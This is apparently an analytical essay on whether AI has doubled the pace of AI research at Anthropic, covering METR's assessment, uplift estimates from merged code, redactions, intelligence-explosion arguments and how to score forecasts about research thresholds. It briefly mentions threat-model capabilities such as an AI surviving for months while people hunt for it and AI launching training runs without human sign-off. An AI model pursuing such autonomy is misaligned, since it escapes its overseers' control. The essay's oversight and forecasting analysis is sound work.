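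The slope also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope was about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends cannot both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from the larger ones' outputs, which would make progress look faster for a while. dprkay guessed that the pace had recently reached about double the old rate, after running at around 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. That seems at least as good a reading of the graph as METR's single straight line, but the error bars may be too wide to distinguish between the two.

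### Other measures of the pace

The AECI covers mostly tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so models may have improved faster on them than on work that requires judgment. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. The newest models' scores, which largely determine the recent slope, therefore depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

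METR's time horizons offer a partial check. A steady rise in points on a capabilities index corresponds roughly to a fixed doubling time for the horizon, so doubling the slope should halve the doubling time. That does not seem to have happened in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR reported the same doubling time in November. This is weak evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, because the time-horizon trend covers public models from every developer and METR changed its tasks during the year. It fits the figure of 1.4 better than 1.9.

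Outsiders can also track revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Todd's figures don't show that Anthropic's own revenue growth sped up.

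### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guessed that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. The AI Futures Project got its figure of 1.7 by combining the 80% with the slope of 1.9. The slope is an average over the year to October 2026, while the 80% describes the end of that period, so 1.7 is right for October only if the pace that month was close to the year's average.

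The cause that started the acceleration may not be the one that sustains it. If better training methods raised the pace in late 2025, their effect should fade as researchers use up the easiest improvements. If progress still stays fast for a year, something else is probably sustaining it. METR believes that AI is the sustaining cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this belief. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

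METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has been growing for years, and steady growth helps continue the old trend. Training compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster, and METR had the data to check whether it did. METR's finding removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but Anthropic may still have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, a possibility Tadepalli raised.

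Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 that METR quoted mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor and the other one of the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic replaced with the label "redacted non-AI factor". They know far more than outside critics, so their disagreement is a good reason to treat 80% as a guess.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". AI could still speed up research a lot if people choose the experiments and judge the results while AI writes the code, runs the tests and analyzes the data. But the speed-up would have to come from making people much more productive.

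### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast.

1. Researchers improve the software side of AI, meaning algorithms and training methods, but progress also comes from training compute, which has not sped up. Software therefore has to make up the whole difference. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from software, then doubling overall progress requires software to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. A share of one half gives 3, and a share of two-thirds gives 2.5. Cotra's estimate was 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
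2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, in a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which software progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the desired gain. Squaring 2 to 3 gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. To sustain a doubled pace without faster growth in computing power, the uplift from AI has to keep rising. After several months of fast progress, Cotra put the uplift needed at around 10, while calling this very uncertain.

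Cotra compared an uplift of 10 in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that everything they do, including thinking and reading, goes ten times as fast. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's figures imply 1.7 for AI alone. If software supplies half of normal progress, it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to match that, which would take a labour uplift of about 5.8 (2.4²) before the third step. At the low end of METR's range, where AI has raised the overall pace to only about 1.2 times normal, an uplift of about 2 would be enough. An uplift of ten is best understood as what a doubling driven entirely by AI would require.

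Cotra noted that an uplift of 10 lines up surprisingly well with informal self-reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. The match is less impressive than it looks, since METR's range is consistent with anything from about 2 to well over 10. Self-reports also have a poor record, as METR's 2025 trial with developers showed. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value. If Anthropic's 12 refers to speed, the same ratio would imply an uplift in value of 6 to 8, which would still be enough for the 1.7.

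### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code merged into a company's shared projects gives an estimate that doesn't depend on people's own sense of how fast they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers now merge eight times as much code on average as they did before AI agents began writing much of it. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

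Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what the eightfold rise would mean for researchers. If coding used to take up a share *β* of their time, and code output has risen by a factor *M* while everything else goes at its old speed, then

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

With half of the time spent on coding, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The share of time spent on coding is the main judgment call, since 40% would give an uplift of 2.3 and 60% would give 3.5. Kwa set the share at 50%, roughly the middle of what people found reasonable when asked.

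Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If extra code were worth little beyond a certain point, researchers would shift their time to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free up a lot of time. If extra code were very valuable, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller gain in speed would be enough. Across most plausible cases, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

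Other problems matter more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the range to 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with access to AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the remaining rise may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as code that charts a project's internal dependencies. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. AI also helps with other work, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

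Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, and Cotra's is for October. The table combines Kwa's basic formula with Cotra's first two steps to show how the pace might have changed over time. It assumes that coding was half of the work and that half of normal progress comes from software.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before | Researcher uplift | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
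| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.34 |

In the first row, AI coding help could have raised the pace by only about 13%, which supports METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. The last row is close to the 1.2-times speedup that Lifland and colleagues assumed for May 2026.

For the figure to rise from 1.34 in the spring to 1.7 in October, the uplift would have to rise from 2.8 to 5.8 in about five months. Faster coding alone could hardly achieve that, since Anthropic's staff would have to merge about 33 times as much code as before (5.8²). If the amount of code doubled again, to 16 times, and AI also made all other research work twice as fast, the uplift would be about 5.7. METR's conclusion about AI therefore holds only if, by autumn, AI was helping a great deal with work other than coding, such as planning experiments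 and interpreting results. In April, Anthropic still described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Self-reports suggest a fast rise. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in March and about 12 in the autumn. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the threefold increase may still be real. Code figures for the summer and autumn would be the simplest way to check, but nobody has published them.

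Kwa also writes that an uplift of 3.5 might be enough for a doubling, far less than Cotra's 10. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than experiment compute. With it, an uplift of 3.5 doubles the pace of research and development (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). Kwa then compared that doubling directly with Anthropic's threshold, leaving out Cotra's first and third steps. Cotra was right to include the first step, because Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, part of which comes from training compute. The third step is harder to quantify.

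### The missing evidence

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate concern, since details of what makes training more efficient are among a company's most valuable secrets. As a result, readers can examine the AECI graph, which METR considered less informative, but have to take much of the rest on trust.

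Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He is probably right about the overall conclusion, because METR settled on an estimate of about 2 after seeing all the evidence, when its public data could have justified 1.4. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it, so it apparently contains no single measurement that would persuade a sceptic.

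METR's judgment deserves considerable weight, partly because its team had not expected to find much acceleration. Brinsa attributes the main estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that some disagreed or were unsure. METR admitted that criticizing the redactions might affect its future access to companies, but it criticized them anyway, writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

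### Sooner automation or a self-sustaining speed-up?

People drew two conclusions from METR's result. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The second is that once it does, progress will keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability, which people often call an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered METR's report strong evidence for the first conclusion and moderate evidence for the second.

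If AI is already better at research than people thought, and is improving faster, then less research remains to be automated and automating the rest should take less time.

The second depends on whether AI's improvement of AI is strong enough to speed up by itself, even if computing power stops growing. Better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research leads to still better models. If each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates. If each round takes longer because ideas run out or experiments become a bottleneck, the acceleration fades. Davidson looked at each link:

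- **From better models to more labour.** A moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful research labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- **From more labour to more research.** Some economists expect that extra labour achieves little without extra computing power for experiments. A doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of this view, but experiments could still become the bottleneck later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, and researchers could not find those without larger training runs.
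- **From more research to better models.** Some of the recent gains seem to have come because progress got easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson thought this link was a little stronger than before.

Doubts about METR's 80% could also strengthen part of the case for an intelligence explosion. If AI did less of the work, ordinary research must have become more productive, which would strengthen the last link. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to revise at least one link upwards. This is a good argument, although it is weaker if the cause was temporary, such as a burst of hiring.

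Cotra was more alarmed, writing that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's result gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues list a simple model of Davidson's that gives a similar date, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without more computing power. Davidson considers that an open question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis, however, so outsiders cannot tell how hard METR looked or where. Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

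### What forecasters had expected for 2026

Most published forecasts of AI's effect in 2026 were lower than METR's estimate. Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3, the clearest example, looks too low for October but fits the first half of the year quite well, since the figures for merged code imply an effect between 1.28 and 1.34. If Greenblatt meant the average over the whole year, the forecast may turn out to be only slightly too low. If it referred to the pace at the end of the year, it was far too low, assuming that METR is right. An effect of 1.7 was also very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's August model, which gave figures for November.

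Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its staff four times as productive in all their work. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring is consistent with that. But METR's October figures imply an uplift of almost 6, so if they are correct, Anthropic went well past fourfold within months.

Kwa's forecast came closest. Around the end of June, Kwa guessed that AI could double the pace of research and development "in the next year or so". If AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 in October, it was most of the way to doubling it four months after the forecast.

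*METR Time Horizons* predicted instead that growth in task lengths would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth of 2025 to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, and expected the slowdown once such training made up a sizable share of their computing budgets. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but AI's growing help with research may be offsetting the expected slowdown.

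## Does the verdict depend on the wording, the date and who judges?

The verdict depends on the wording, the date and who judges. For example, a hypothetical forecast from January 2026 might say that "an AI research threshold will be crossed by the end of 2026". By early December, that forecast had come true under two common readings, looked false under two others, and could not be judged under a fifth. Some of these verdicts also change depending on which date counts as the crossing or who decides.

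### Five readings of one forecast

Suppose one forecaster gave the statement a 70% chance and another gave it 30%. Before anyone can score them, the forecasters have to agree on which threshold they meant, which event sets the date of the crossing, who decides whether it happened, and what to do if nobody decides. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the 70% forecast gets 0.09 if the statement is true (0.3²) and 0.49 if it is false (0.7²). The 30% forecast gets the reverse.

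| Reading | Verdict in early December 2026 | Score for 70% | Score for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Undecided: Anthropic last ruled in February, then dropped the threshold | None | None |
| AI can stand in for all of Anthropic's research staff | False so far: Anthropic's newest released model is not close | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| The pace of progress has doubled, under Anthropic's current test | True: Anthropic's ruling of November 10 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
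| A model reaches OpenAI's High level | True: OpenAI's ruling of November 17 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| AI 2027's superhuman coder exists | False so far: no published evidence of one | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Each forecaster wins twice, so anyone who picks the reading afterwards can make either of them look better.

The verdict on the doubled pace depends on what the forecaster meant. The forecast is true if an expected doubling counts, as Anthropic's policy allows. If the forecaster meant a doubling already visible in finished models, the forecast is undecided, because METR's estimate is about 2 times but could be as low as 1.3. If the forecaster meant that AI alone had doubled the pace, the forecast is more likely false than true, because the best estimate is about 1.7 times.

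The entry-level reading may never be decided, because no developer now has a reason to rule on it. Even Anthropic's staff did not all read that threshold the same way. In the survey behind the February ruling, 11 of the 16 respondents initially answered that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to meet it. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either "been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

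Naming a company's own threshold helps only if the forecaster also names the policy version. Anthropic's policy page lists versions 3.1 to 3.4, which took effect between April and July 2026, starting only weeks after version 3.0. A January forecast about "Anthropic's threshold" would have referred to text that was out of date by the end of February.

### Which date counts as the crossing?

If the deadline were September 30, 2026, and the threshold still meant a doubled pace, the verdict would depend on which date counts. The forecast is false if the date of the ruling counts, because Anthropic ruled on November 10. It may be true if the date when the models became good enough counts, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, almost four months before the ruling, had already crossed the threshold.

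A model has its abilities once its developer has trained it, but outsiders rarely learn when training finished. For research thresholds, the date of internal use matters most, because a model can speed up a company's research as soon as staff have it. Anthropic's chart of code per employee in *When AI builds itself* marks Claude Mythos Preview both when staff got access and when it came out. Release dates are public, but models that a company never releases don't have one. Assessments and rulings come later still, or at least on a schedule that has little to do with the model.

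Scoring should therefore use the date of internal use for forecasts about what AI can do, if the developer will disclose it, and the date of the ruling for forecasts about what a company will announce. Judging a capability forecast by the ruling date penalizes people who were right about the technology but wrong about when the developer would rule on it.

Benchmark trends add a further delay. Researchers have to find an improvement, test it and build it into a training run before it can raise any model's score, and it then takes several models to establish a new slope.

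Suppose a company's capabilities index normally rises 1.5 points a month. On January 1 its research doubles in speed, and new research takes five months to reach a finished model. The index keeps rising at its old rate until June 1, then rises 3 points a month. By September 1 it has gained 22.5 points over the past year, only 1.25 times the usual 18. The yearly gain does not double until the following June, 17 months after the research sped up. Measuring over a shorter period would show the change sooner but would rely on fewer models.

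With a five-month delay, METR's slope of 1.9 for the year to October 2026 would mostly reflect research done between about May 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's current pace might then be higher than the slope suggests, but it would also be harder to credit AI with the measured speed-up, because AI helped much less with research in 2025.

Anthropic avoided the delay by ruling on what it expected. The drawback is that predictions of the ruling are then scored against Anthropic's own forecast. If the next models do not show a doubling, people who predicted the ruling will still have been right about it. A second score, based on those models, would show whether they were right about the pace.

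### Who should judge?

In early November, Anthropic and Cotra both concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, METR gave an estimate without saying whether the policy's test was met, and one reader of the public graph estimated a speed-up well below 2x.

Part of the disagreement is about baselines. METR compared the past year with an earlier average, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with its fastest extended period of progress before AI helped much. If Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year on average in the earlier period and 29 in the recent one, the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one. If the fastest extended period averaged 18 points a year, the recent rate is 1.6 times that. Bot Mutiny reported that METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

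**Developers** have the most evidence and the most at stake. A crossing brings extra security work and attention from regulators, but it can also impress investors. Mowshowitz expects a company to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically has not. If he is right, forecasters need to predict how worried a company will be, and the threshold's exact wording matters less.

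Anthropic's record supports this only in part. In July it rewrote its test to exclude a case it thought should not count. Four months later it declared the stricter test met, which a company trying to avoid a crossing would be unlikely to do.

METR has less at stake commercially, but it needs the companies' cooperation, and the terms of its reviews have varied. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's May review altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also subject to a veto, and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. For the November assessment of acceleration, METR saw far more material and could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, but Anthropic then redacted most of the best evidence, so readers could check less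 of METR's reasoning than in the other two reviews.

Forecasters usually have no inside access to the AI companies, and they want to have been right. The AI 2027 group, for example, graded its own scenario and had to choose how to weight the results. People who judge from published documents don't have that stake in the outcome, but they see little of the companies' unreleased models.

The best argument for letting developers judge their own models is that they can act quickly. OpenAI tightened its security within a day of concluding that it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills in its Astra model, and an outside panel would probably take longer. Developers also understand their own research better than an outside reviewer can after eleven weeks.

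The developer writes the test, holds the evidence, rules on whether its model has crossed the threshold, and bears the consequences if it rules that it has. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls Anthropic's risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Chan and Huamani add that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report.

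Developers should probably keep the power to trigger precautions, because wrongly ruling that a model has crossed a threshold does little harm compared with ruling so too late. But that is a poor reason to let them decide whether forecasts came true. An outside estimate with a stated range, such as METR's, is a better basis for judging forecasts, even when it leaves the question open.

### Three kinds of "no"

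People often treat every ruling short of "crossed" as a "no", but such rulings can mean quite different things.

- **Not crossed.** There is good evidence against a crossing, usually because the model fails at work it would need to do. Anthropic's ruling on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was of this kind.
- **Cannot be ruled out.** The tests no longer exclude a crossing, though they do not establish one either. OpenAI said this about Astra's hacking skills in August 2026.
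- **Not yet shown.** Nobody has demonstrated a crossing, perhaps because nobody has run an adequate test. No one has shown an AI that survives for months while people hunt for it, but no one has staged such a hunt.

The difference matters for scoring. If *p* is the forecast and *q* is the chance, given all the evidence, that the crossing happened, then

expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

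If "not crossed" leaves a 5% chance of a crossing, the 70% forecast has an expected score of 0.47 and the 30% forecast 0.11, close to their scores under a plain "no". If "cannot be ruled out" leaves a 30% chance, the expected scores are 0.37 and 0.21, so the 30% forecast is still better, by 0.16. Recording that ruling as a plain "no" would widen its lead to 0.40, while recording it as a "yes" would put the 70% forecast ahead by 0.40. When nothing useful has been tested, *q*, the chance of a crossing, is little more than the scorer's opinion, and it is better to leave the forecast unscored.

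Anthropic reported that none of the participants in its February survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw no chance would have given the same answer. METR also worried about the framing, because one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". And Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

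The survey alone justified only the verdict "cannot be ruled out". METR's tests and months of public use later justified "not crossed". METR recommended adding a survey answer such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people write in any percentage, and either change would have taken Anthropic almost no effort.

### Measures that would make forecasts scorable

METR had already written a good model for a question about the pace of progress. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), it asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Fitting six years of growth into two is a threefold acceleration. Anthropic once estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold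 a year over those six years. At that rate, the question would require growth of about 1.8 billion-fold (35⁶) in two years.

The question specifies a quantity, a baseline and a deadline, and it can be settled without deciding how much of the speed-up came from AI. But effective compute is hard to measure, and two years is a long time to wait for an answer.

A capabilities index is easier to follow, but its units are partly a matter of choice. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the Epoch Capabilities Index converts test scores to ability with an assumed S-shaped curve. On one test, the curve might count a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Other curves can fit the data just as well but give different gaps. Time horizons have the same problem. Measured in plain hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress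 combined, but hardly anyone believes that progress was really that large.

Lewis concludes that no existing measure can show how fast AI is "really" improving. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's test, but less of a problem for a forecast about a named index, because the forecaster and the judge only have to use the same version of the same scale. The version matters because units can change. Epoch's score for GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 purely because Epoch changed the units.

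*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which would help with the readings in the table. The most direct measure of whether AI could replace researchers is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams on a wide range of tasks, the people would be adding little.

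Such experiments are expensive, and they are getting harder to run as keen users of AI stay away. METR (2026) added in the February update on its own trials that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour had probably put off other people as well, and that some developers now chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI agents. A company could avoid some of these problems by assigning tasks to its own staff, but it would then be evaluating itself again.

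Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the pace of progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score. This gives a clear number, but one that depends on the scale of training. In one comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A forecast using this measure would therefore have to specify the size of the training run as well as the score.

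OpenAI's High level depends on how much AI helps each researcher. Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code but noted that coding is only part of the job, and others at METR disagreed with the modelling. Software that records how researchers spend their time would help measure how much of the job is coding. It would not measure the quality of the work, and staff might reasonably object to being watched.

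The number of researchers a company employs is a bad measure of how far AI has automated its research. As Chan and colleagues explain, people can become more valuable while AI automates the work around them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without researchers altogether.

The easiest measure to score may be a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval. Scoring the forecast "By the end of 2027, Anthropic will let an AI launch a large training run without human sign-off" would require only a definition of "large" and someone who has seen the list. The list would reflect a company's trust in its models as well as their ability.

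Companies will not want to publish all of this, because some of it would reveal their research plans. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Forecasters would need less information than that. An auditor with access to the records could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to a question written in advance, and keep the underlying numbers private.
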